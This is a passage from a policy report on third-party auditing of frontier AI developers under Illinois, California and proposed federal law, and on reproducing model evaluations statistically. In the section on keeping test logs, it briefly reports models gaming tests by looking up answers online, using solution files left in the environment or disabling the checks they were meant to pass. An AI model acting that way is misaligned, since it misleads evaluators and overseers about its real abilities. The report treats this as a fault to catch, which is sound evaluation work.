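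Registration does little to show that an auditor is competent. An applicant provides its name, a description of its services, its standard procedure and any accreditations it holds. It doesn't have to be accredited or pass an exam. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

The rules on registered auditors' conduct are more demanding. Auditors may not audit their own work, and their reports must describe the limits of the audit, including any important gaps in access or evidence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. However, AB 1405 gives auditors no right of access and does not require clients to publish the reports they receive.

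California also requires registered auditors to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years. This could conflict with the security rules that Illinois allows developers to set. If one audit covered both states' laws, a developer that barred the auditor from keeping any materials could force it to break California's rule. The developer and auditor would have to negotiate, and the auditor could cite California's rule as a good reason to keep its evidence.

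The California bill's rules on moving between auditor and client became stricter, then looser. An early version barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. In 2025 a State Assembly committee amended the bill to restrict this "revolving door" further, and a later version also barred an audit if the client had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. Under the enacted law, people doing an audit may not seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on it. The 12-month rule for former employees remains, but only for those who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

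An auditor can therefore apply for a job with the client days after signing the report. Few people understand frontier models well, and a year's ban might keep some of them out of auditing, which is an argument for the looser rule. But an auditor who hopes to work for the client has a reason to be lenient even before applying, and a ban that ends with the audit doesn't remove that reason.

Licensed accountants must register like everyone else, but if they follow their profession's rules, the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and on most of the report's contents. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates.

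The exemption makes some sense because accountants already have detailed rules on independence and a regulator that can discipline them. But it is wider than that reason supports. It also covers the requirement that the audit team have the specialist skills for the job, and any further professional standards that the agency adopts later. An accounting firm would instead have to meet its own profession's rule on competence, which accountants did not write with AI in mind. If the agency later tightened its standards for AI auditors, accountants could continue under the old ones.

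### California's designated IVOs

SB 813 does not require any auditor to become an IVO or any company to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish the requirements for applicants, the criteria for judging them and the procedure for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. SB 813 sets no date for the first designation.

An applicant explains its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the client's control. Universities and nonprofits may apply. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result.

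The two laws use the same definition of a covered audit, so from 2029 an IVO that conducts covered audits will need to register as well. A company could then hire an IVO, an ordinary registered auditor or nobody. SB 813 also allows an organisation to become an IVO without doing compliance audits, so a laboratory could specialise in measuring what models can do, which the Illinois audit leaves out. It would still depend on developers for access, because SB 813 gives IVOs no right to it either.

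Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but it does not have to report its findings. These reports would help a second assessor understand how an IVO works, but not reproduce a particular result.

SB 813 could matter most in court. An earlier version, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), had the Attorney General designate private certifiers of AI models. If a certified model later injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption. In the enacted law, an audit performed to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

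A court can thus consider an audit, whether or not it comes from an IVO, and still find the developer at fault. The audit can count against the developer, for example if the auditor warned about the problem that caused the injury and the developer ignored the warning. The original presumption would have protected developers much more, and it is hard to justify before anyone knows how good the certifiers are.

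### Virginia's study and the bills in Congress

Earlier versions of Virginia's SB 384 would have created a licensing system for IVOs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The version enacted in 2026 instead directs a state commission on technology and science to study how such a system might develop.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Under section 112, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license and oversee IVOs (summarised in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). CAISI is a Commerce Department office that tests frontier models for developers who volunteer them.

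Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The IVO would check compliance, as in Illinois, but also judge whether the developer's measures against catastrophic risk were adequate. The director could order extra audits, for example after a serious safety incident, but no agency could veto a model's release. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the draft would also shield IVOs from liability and give CAISI $100 million a year, partly to run the audit programme.

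On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, presents it as part of the same framework. The bill assigns the compliance check and the judgement about safety to different kinds of assessor.

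This bill defines a *large* developer as one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It would need an annual audit of compliance with its own framework, a requirement worded much like the one in Illinois. The auditor would not need a licence. A *very large* developer, which has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion, would also have to retain a licensed IVO to report at least every six months on whether the developer's safety measures were adequate. Including the annual audit, it would receive at least three outside reports a year.

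The bill also fills several gaps in the Illinois act. Both kinds of assessor would get access to records, staff and systems as well as materials. A very large developer could impose only "narrowly tailored" security rules. The IVO would have to describe any important limit on its access in its report, which would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it.

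A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the whole AI industry, whereas the state laws address an assessor's ties to the company it assesses. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This rule would give a paid assessor a strong reason to report faults despite its commercial interest in keeping the client happy.

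The test the IVO must apply is much less satisfactory, because two competent IVOs could examine the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose two IVOs agree that the worst realistic misuse of a model would kill 100,000 people. If one puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 and the other at 1 in 1,000, their expected losses are one life and 100 lives. Nobody has the data to settle which is right, and each IVO would also have to weigh its figure against an equally uncertain estimate of the benefits. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments under the bill, and could use those regulations to reduce the problem.

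If an IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, initially for up to 45 days. Congress's audit office would report every year on the market for IVOs and their independence from the industry.

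### What federal law would do to the state rules

Both federal proposals would override, or *preempt*, some state laws. The June draft would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expected it to affect the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois most. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office names the same three state laws as targets, even though the word "new" might seem to exclude existing laws.

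California's two new laws might survive federal preemption because they regulate auditors more than developers. The Illinois audit requirement probably would not, and the federal audit would not fully replace it because the thresholds differ. For example, if a company trains frontier models, had $600 million in revenue last year and has spent $800 million on AI development in three years, Illinois would require an audit, but the FRONTIER Act would not because the company has spent less than $1 billion. If federal law removed the Illinois requirement, neither law would require the company to have an audit.

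The Illinois act avoids duplication more gently, by letting the state designate a federal law as equivalent if, among other conditions, that law requires independent audits that are at least as strict. A developer could then comply with the federal law instead, but a company not covered by the federal audit requirement would still need an Illinois audit.

Passage of these federal proposals is not imminent. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since its referral there on 23 July. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for the committee to take it up in September and wanted to add rules on containing models. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none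 of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

| Rule or proposal | Mandatory or voluntary | Who may assess | Who licenses assessors | Access | Publication | Start date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois act | Mandatory, yearly, for large frontier developers | A competent third party without a financial interest | Nobody | All materials reasonably necessary; the developer may restrict notes and copies | Summary and redacted report | 1 January 2028 |
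| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register; no duty to have an audit | Registered auditors | Government Operations Agency registers them | No right of access | None required | 1 January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary | Auditors that meet the agency's criteria | Government Operations Agency designates them | No right of access | None required for audit results | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
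| Great American AI Act (draft) | Mandatory, every six months, for large frontier developers | Licensed IVOs | Director of CAISI | Unredacted materials and other necessary information, with reasonable security limits | Enforcement authorities could receive findings | Within a year of enactment |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers (bill) | Mandatory, yearly | A competent third party without a financial interest | Nobody | Materials, records, staff and systems; the developer may restrict notes and copies | Summary and redacted report | One year after enactment |
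| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (bill) | Mandatory, with reports at least every six months | Licensed IVOs | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | As above, with narrowly tailored limits | Report goes to the government and the developer together | One year after the first IVO with capacity gets a licence |

### Standards, duplication and cost

The most serious objection to all these schemes is that there is no agreed way to audit an AI developer. The Illinois act requires "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing. Such standards can cover how an auditor plans the work and documents the evidence, but not whether 200 questions are a good test of knowledge about pathogens. AB 1405 partly allows for this gap by requiring auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

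The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, opposed SB 813 largely for this reason. It argued that California should decide which uses of AI need outside verification before creating official verifiers. It also objected that an IVO would not need minimum experience, accreditation or independently validated methods, even though customers and courts might treat the state's designation as a sign of quality. It preferred that California rely on international standards and existing accreditation systems.

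The complaint about qualifications is fair, because SB 813 lists factors for the agency to consider but leaves it to decide how much experience or validation is enough. The agency can still set strict criteria, and the quality of the scheme depends on whether it does. The working groups that advise the agency must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, so the companies that IVOs will assess will have a say in the criteria.

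The argument for waiting is weaker. The EU took a comparable route, relying on European standards organisations and existing accreditation bodies, and both its standards and its notified bodies are late. The Business Software Alliance recommends impact assessments and risk management programmes instead, but companies carry these out themselves, so they do not address the reason for having an outside assessor.

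Supporters of SB 813 say that California has to act because Congress has not. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, makes this argument and adds that outside evaluation was a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel on AI. A voluntary scheme lets the state learn which assessors are competent before it requires companies to use them, but the developers with the most to hide can decline to take part.

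The audits may not remain voluntary in practice. The Business Software Alliance warned that companies may buy them as a legal defence, and asked legislators to rule out using the lack of an audit to establish negligence. The enacted law rules out liability based solely on failure to follow a standard, but it does not mention the lack of an audit. Some legal pressure to get audited is probably useful if the standards are good, but if they are poor, companies will pay for audits that protect them in court and reveal little about the risk.

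The largest developers could face an Illinois audit, federal audits and outside evaluation under the EU's Code of Practice, all covering some of the same documents. MLex (2026) expects other states to follow California next year. SB 813 directs the agency to accept, where practicable, work done for similar requirements elsewhere, which is a less drastic solution to duplication than abolishing the state rules. Some overlap is also worthwhile, since a second assessor may catch what the first missed.

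The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry objections to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime". The cost of a yearly compliance audit is unlikely to strain a company with over $500 million in revenue. California's annual registration fee could be a heavier burden for small auditors. The law caps total fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme, but if few auditors register, each may have to pay a large share.

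Qualified people may be harder to find than funding. The FRONTIER Act allows for this by delaying the duty to hire an IVO until a year after the first IVO with spare capacity is licensed. Illinois has no such provision, and its audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, the same day California's criteria for IVOs are due. Developers will therefore probably have to choose their first auditors before any state has designated one.

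## What an outside party needs to reproduce an evaluation

To reproduce a test result, an outsider needs the same model and test, and has to run and score the test the same way. For a language model, this means matching about ten conditions, and changing almost any of them can change the result.

Most of the laws described so far do not go into this much detail. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires model evaluations to be reproducible. Its examples of how a developer can show this are having an independent party repeat the evaluation, securely giving the AI Office its data, code and documentation, peer review, and using public tools. Since independent repetition is only one example, a developer could claim that a result is reproducible before anyone has reproduced it.

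### The conditions that have to match

Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 62% of 200 questions about laboratory work correctly. An outside laboratory that wants to check this figure needs the following from the developer:

- The exact model version. Developers often sell successive versions under one name, and the version they tested may never have gone on sale. The company that runs a model for customers can also alter it, for example by storing its weights less precisely to save memory. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from nine countries and the EU, warns that two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities.
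- The system prompt, which is the standing instruction a model receives before each question. An instruction to answer briefly can stop a model from working through a hard problem, and one that urges caution about biology can make it refuse. The wording around each question can have similar effects.
- The sampling settings. A language model picks each piece of text at random from a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the likeliest. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, imagines a true/false test on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between one third and certainty, so its average score is 67%. At a temperature of zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets every question right where its chance was above half, and scores 75%. Even at zero, two runs can differ, partly because the provider's computers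 process requests in varying batches.
- The scaffold and tools. With a search tool, a model can look up what it does not know. If the model works as an agent, its score also depends on how many steps it may take and whether it can retry after an error.
- The token budget, which limits how much text the model may produce, including any reasoning before the answer. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) A model that reaches the limit before it answers normally gets no marks.
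- Whether safeguards were on. A refusal usually counts as a wrong answer, so a model can look less capable than it would be for someone who gets round its safeguards. The effect can also go the other way. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, point to two tests in an OpenAI report on which the version with safeguards scored higher.
- The test items, and how the developer chose them if it used only part of a longer test. For its o3 model, OpenAI used a published test of laboratory protocols but turned the multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. An outsider who downloaded the published test would be running an easier one.
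- The grading method. A strict answer key may reject a correct answer in different units. If another AI model does the marking, the outsider needs that model's version and instructions too, because some models mark answers from their own family more generously.
- The number of runs and the way of combining them. If a model has an even chance of solving a problem, it scores 50% on average with one attempt. If the developer counts the problem as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, the figure is 97%.
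- The rules for excluding runs. If 20 of the 200 attempts crash and the model gets 110 of the rest right, it scores 55% with the crashes counted as wrong and 61% with them left out.

If the hiring tool always gives the same application the same score, a second laboratory would need only the version of the tool, the applications, the scoring script and the rule for incomplete applications. If the vendor built the tool on a language model, most of the ten conditions apply to it as well.

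Developers rarely publish this information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with the bare minimum of temperature and token limit, plus a few further details for tests of agents. At least one of these was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric. The token limit was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. In the 180 cases where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and test, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none. Some of the missing settings may appear in papers that the database did not capture, but an outsider would still have to find them.

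### What has to be kept

Someone also has to keep the evidence from the original run, or a later assessor will have only a percentage to compare against. The International Network recommends keeping full logs of what the model received and produced, and separate logs of any AI model that graded the outputs. The evaluator should label each log so nobody confuses a trial run with the final one, and record the exact version of the test code.

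A percentage score can hide serious faults that the test logs reveal. Models sometimes score well by searching for the answers online, finding a solution file left in the test environment, or disabling the check they were supposed to pass. The logs also show whether the evaluator discarded any attempts. But they are good evidence only if nobody has edited them. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) recommends tamper-evident logs of what a high-risk system does, and an evaluator could protect test logs in the same way. One method is to publish a *hash* of the file, a short code that anyone can recompute and that changes if the file does.

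Item-level results record which questions the model got right in each run. For one run of the 200-question test, they are a list of 200 ones and zeros. This list is far more useful to an outsider than the total score. It takes up almost no space, and if the evaluator identifies the questions by number, it reveals nothing about their content.

The model is the hardest thing to keep. Once a developer retires it, outsiders can only reread the logs, not rerun the test. To make a rerun possible, the developer would have to store the weights and the software, filters and system prompt used with them, and be able to restart the whole system when an assessor asks, though it would not have to keep selling the model. If an AI model scored the answers, somebody has to keep that model too, and it may belong to another company.

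An archived model lets an assessor check whether last year's claim was correct at the time, which matters in an investigation or a lawsuit even if the product has since changed. But archiving the model does not keep the old finding relevant. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and expire automatically when any of them stops being true.

### Telling a real discrepancy from chance

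Two honest runs of the same test rarely give exactly the same score. Reuel and colleagues examined 181 groups of results in which more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, and found differences of more than 5% within 51.9% of the groups. The 5% threshold is fixed and makes no allowance for chance, so it is unclear how many of these differences are meaningful.

Suppose the outside laboratory runs the 200 questions and gets 55%, against the developer's 62%. If it has only the two totals, it can work out the margin of error with formulas that Miller sets out. The *standard error* measures how far a score would typically vary by chance. For a score p on n questions marked right or wrong, it is:

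SE = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

Developer: √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) = 0.034

Outsider: √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200) = 0.035

The standard error of the gap combines the two, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error:

SE of gap = √(0.034² + 0.035²) = 0.049

Margin = 1.96 × 0.049 = 0.096

The gap is therefore 7 points plus or minus 9.6, a range from −2.6 to 16.6. Because the range includes zero, the totals do not show whether the two runs really differ.

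Now suppose the developer hands over its item-level results, and the laboratory compares them with its own:

| | Outsider right | Outsider wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer right | 100 | 24 | 124 |
| Developer wrong | 10 | 66 | 76 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

For each question, the laboratory subtracts its own result from the developer's. The difference d is +1 for the 24 questions that only the developer's run solved, −1 for the 10 that only the outsider's run solved, and 0 for the other 166. The average difference is (24 − 10) / 200 = 0.07, the same gap as before, but its standard error is smaller:

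Paired SE = √( Σ(d − average d)² / (n − 1) / n ) = √(33.02 / 199 / 200) = 0.029

Margin = 1.96 × 0.029 = 0.056

The gap is now 7 points, plus or minus 5.6, so it is a real discrepancy. The 34 questions on which the runs disagreed also support this, because they split 24 to 10. If the set-ups had been identical, each of these questions would have been equally likely to go either way, and a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 40 tries.

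Pairing helps because questions that are hard in one run tend to be hard in the other. The first calculation leaves this out and treats the results as if the two parties had used different questions. If the runs had agreed no more often than expected by chance, about 56 questions would have been answered correctly only in the developer's run and 42 only in the outsider's, and pairing would have made no difference.

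The laboratory cannot tell from the calculation who made the mistake, if anyone did, so it would read the logs for the 24 questions that were solved only in the developer's run. It might find that in its own run the model reached the token limit before answering 12 of them. If it raised the limit and the model then got those 12 right, with everything else unchanged, the laboratory's score would be 61%, one point below the developer's. It should rerun all 200 questions, though, because rerunning only the failures can raise the score but not lower it.

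The margin of 5.6 may also be too narrow. The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but many tests ask several questions about one passage. Miller found that allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test. The problem may be common. Messing (2026), as summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small. If that were true here, the margin would be over 9 points and the laboratory could no longer call the discrepancy real.

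More runs would help. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that the randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging repeated runs can reveal differences several times smaller. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise, because that changes the behaviour under test. The laboratory should also run its own set-up twice. If the two results differ by 7 points, it has no reason to suspect the developer.

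### How many questions it takes

A test of 200 questions is too small for many of the comparisons people want to make. An assessor who compares totals from two runs and wants to detect a gap of 3 points, with scores near 60%, needs this many questions in each run:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.03² ≈ 4,200

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real gap (5% significance). The 0.84 gives the assessor an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 3 points (80% power). If the assessor has item-level results and the runs disagree on 17% of the questions, as in the example, about 1,500 questions would be enough. With only 200 questions and no pairing, the assessor could reliably detect only a gap of about 14 points or more.

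Public rankings of models often do not account for these limits. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed one comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correcting for multiple testing.

Using separate questions for prompt tuning and final scoring is good practice, but it can make the shortage of questions worse. Evaluators often try several prompts to get the best from a model, and if they report the score on the same questions, it will be too high. The International Network therefore suggests, as a starting point, using 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score. With 200 questions, this leaves 40 to 60 for the final score, which gives a margin of error of 12 to 15 points on a single score near 60%.

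A small enough test will almost never detect a significant gap, so finding none does not show that the results match. To confirm a result, the two parties should agree in advance on a tolerance, say 3 points, and then check that the whole range of plausible gaps falls within it. At the same 17% rate of disagreement, this takes over 700 questions even if the two scores are identical.

### What the reporting standards ask for

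In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote in its notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for reproducible evaluation were "only beginning to emerge". Two earlier proposals, STREAM and audit cards, cover much of what a report should contain. STREAM concentrates on the test, while audit cards give more attention to the assessor and its relationship with the developer.

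STREAM is a checklist for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

1. the threat the test is relevant to, and what score would be worrying;
2. the number and type of questions, and how the evaluator graded the answers;
3. the model version, safeguards, prompts and tools;
4. the scores, with their uncertainty and the number of runs;
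5. how well people do on the same test, or another point of comparison;
6. what the developer concludes, and what would prove it wrong.

A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. For example, it gets half a point for listing the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, but a full point requires much more detail, including the token limit and the temperature. The information has to be in the report itself, so details that appear only in the original paper on the test earn no credit.

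McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A developer could describe a poor test in full and get a perfect score, although readers could then see that the test was poor. They also acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not let others replicate a result, because the model, scaffold or questions may be private. None of the 28 criteria requires item-level results, so an outsider with a perfect STREAM report could still be unable to reduce the margin of 9.6 points. Adding this requirement would take developers very little work.

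*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every audit report cover six subjects: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Throughout the report, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They should also state what would make the findings obsolete, such as further training of the model.

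In the worked example, an audit card would help a reader decide how much weight to give the outsider's 55%. A laboratory that had two days, with the safeguards on, could easily have got worse performance from the model than the developer did. If it competes with the developer, it might also have had less reason to try to get the model's best performance.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 frontier-model evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for describing how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. The scores suggest that evaluators were much more willing to describe their methods than their dealings with the developer, though reporting may have improved since then.

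### Openness against security

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this material private, but those reasons do not apply to most of the ten conditions. Disclosing a token limit, a temperature, a number of runs or a rule about crashed attempts would not reveal test answers or help anyone make a weapon. Yet nearly all the results that Reuel and colleagues collected omit token limits and temperatures. The case for secrecy is much stronger for the questions, some details of the scaffold, the methods of getting round safeguards, and the model.

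Test questions are difficult to share because developers train models on text from the internet. If an evaluator publishes its questions, later models may be trained on the answers, and a high score may show only that a model has memorized them. Evaluators usually keep the questions, or at least the answers, private, but then outsiders cannot check them for errors or run the test themselves.

Giving the questions to a trusted body avoids part of this problem. Defense One (2026) describes a NIST programme, AITE, that runs models on blind data not intended for training them, starting with image analysis in fields such as genomics. The same body can test many models on the same questions and repeat its own tests. Everyone else has to trust that its questions are good, so it should publish a few representative examples and occasionally retire some questions for outsiders to inspect.

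Some questions are also dangerous to publish even if they never leak into training data. A good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen more transmissible may contain information that would help someone do it. STREAM lets a developer leave such details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party confirms in the report what it saw. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details with such organisations.

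This kind of confirmation is weaker than a reproduction, because the third party may have read the questions and found them sensible without running any of them. If it has the questions and access to the model, it should rerun at least a random sample and publish the result for each question, identified only by number. Readers would then learn how closely the two runs agreed without seeing the questions.

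Limits on copying, such as those Illinois allows, can leave an auditor with no evidence to hand on. If someone challenges the report, a second auditor has to start again with whatever the developer chooses to show. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. More people would then see the conclusions, but the logs behind them may still be only on the developer's computers.

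One remedy is for the developer to keep a sealed evidence file with the logs, item-level results and settings, while the auditor's report includes the file's hash, which reveals nothing about the contents. A second auditor could later open the file on the developer's premises and use the hash to confirm that it was the one the first auditor saw. The developer could still lose or destroy the file, so the law or the contract would have to require the developer to keep it.

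### When to ask for replication instead

Reproducing an evaluation is the best way to check whether a developer reported its own test accurately. An outsider who uses the original materials can trace a discrepancy to a particular setting or question, as in the worked example. Reproduction is most valuable when a decision depends on the score itself, such as when a developer has promised to delay a release if the score passes 50%.

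In a separate statistical report, AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The public usually cares more about the wider accuracy than about the score on 200 particular questions. Reproducing an evaluation mainly helps with accuracy on the fixed test. To learn about the wider accuracy, an assessor needs to replicate the evaluation with questions it writes itself.

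Replication also avoids many of the security problems. The assessor does not need the developer's questions, answer key or logs, and newly written questions of its own cannot have leaked. It still needs access to the model and should know which version it has and whether the safeguards are on. If the developer has retired the tested version, the assessor can still test whether the conclusion holds for the current one.

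When an outside assessor writes new questions instead of reusing the developer's, a disagreement is harder to interpret. If the model scores 62% on the developer's questions and 45% on the assessor's, the assessor's questions may be harder. The assessor can check by giving both tests to an older model. If the older model also does much worse on the new questions, the two tests probably differ in difficulty, and the developer's score may be accurate. Good questions on specialised subjects are also expensive to write, so it makes sense to reproduce a small part of the original test first, in case the developer has made a simple mistake.

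When a developer cites a low score to argue that its model is safe, it is better to ask for replication than reproduction, because an outsider who copies a weak set-up will get the same low score. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* partly addresses this by requiring evaluators to try at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as its likely misusers would. In the earlier Illinois example, an exact reproduction of the developer's pathogen test would give about 40% again, while an assessor whose own test allowed more attempts and a search tool might get 65%.

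## What happened when evaluations were rerun

Outsiders who rerun a test of an AI model often get a different score, sometimes by a wide margin, usually because the model or the set-up has changed in a way the original report did not describe. Scores can agree well on simple tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many tests of AI models, found that developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, match those from independent runs.

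### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished maths problems that Epoch AI curates. Earlier models had solved less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI released o3 the following April, and it scored about 10% when Epoch AI ran its own test (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

OpenAI confirmed to the ARC Prize Foundation that the released model was different from the one OpenAI had tested in December. The foundation, a nonprofit, had tested the December version on its own ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives scores of 76% and 88% for the December version at two levels of computing power, and 41% and 53% for the released one. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products, and users could not give it as much computing power as the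 December version had used. The December version had also trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, so it may have had an advantage on those puzzles that it lacked elsewhere.

The FrontierMath runs differed in other ways too. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI got the higher score with aggressive computing settings and had also published a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's 10%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI may also have used a more powerful scaffold, and the December test had 180 problems while the April test had 290.

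The new problems cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on the original 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If Epoch AI kept those problems when it enlarged the set to 290, apart from at most the ten it made public, the December system had already solved at least 35 of the 290, more than the 29 that make up a 10% score. Chance cannot explain the whole gap either, because the margin of error on the 15-point difference is about 7 points. The other possible causes are differences in the model, the computing power and the scaffold, and no outsider can separate their effects without the December model and OpenAI's set-up.

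There was a similar gap for a smaller model, o3-mini, which scored 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch AI's. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI as saying of OpenAI, "We lack full insight into their methods."

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. This made people suspicious of the original score, but the rerun cannot show whether that access helped, because so much else changed between the two evaluations.

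Both o3 scores came from a faulty test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. A perfect reproduction in 2025 would have repeated those errors. Epoch AI had already made other changes, including a tenfold increase in the token budget in November 2025, because models kept running out of tokens. It then reran only a selection of recent models, so some older scores still come from runs with the smaller budget.

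### The same model with a different scaffold

A newer case isolates the effect of the scaffold much better. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The standard scaffold carried forward only the notes the model selected. A second scaffold used OpenAI's features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensing long conversations.

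ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with OpenAI's features. When the testers set the model to low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%, respectively. A report that gave only the model's name and a score could accurately have used any of these four numbers.

ARC Prize now publishes results from both the standard scaffold and the more favourable one, and labels them. The standard scaffold is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms. The more favourable scaffold is usually right for testing dangerous abilities, since the aim is to match what someone misusing the model could do.

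The effect is often smaller than this but still large enough to matter. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model.

### Identical requests, different answers

A language model may give different answers to the same request even at a temperature of zero, where it always picks the most likely next piece of text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, tested this by sending an open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

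All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". From there, the model continues from different text, so the answers can diverge further.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total:

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

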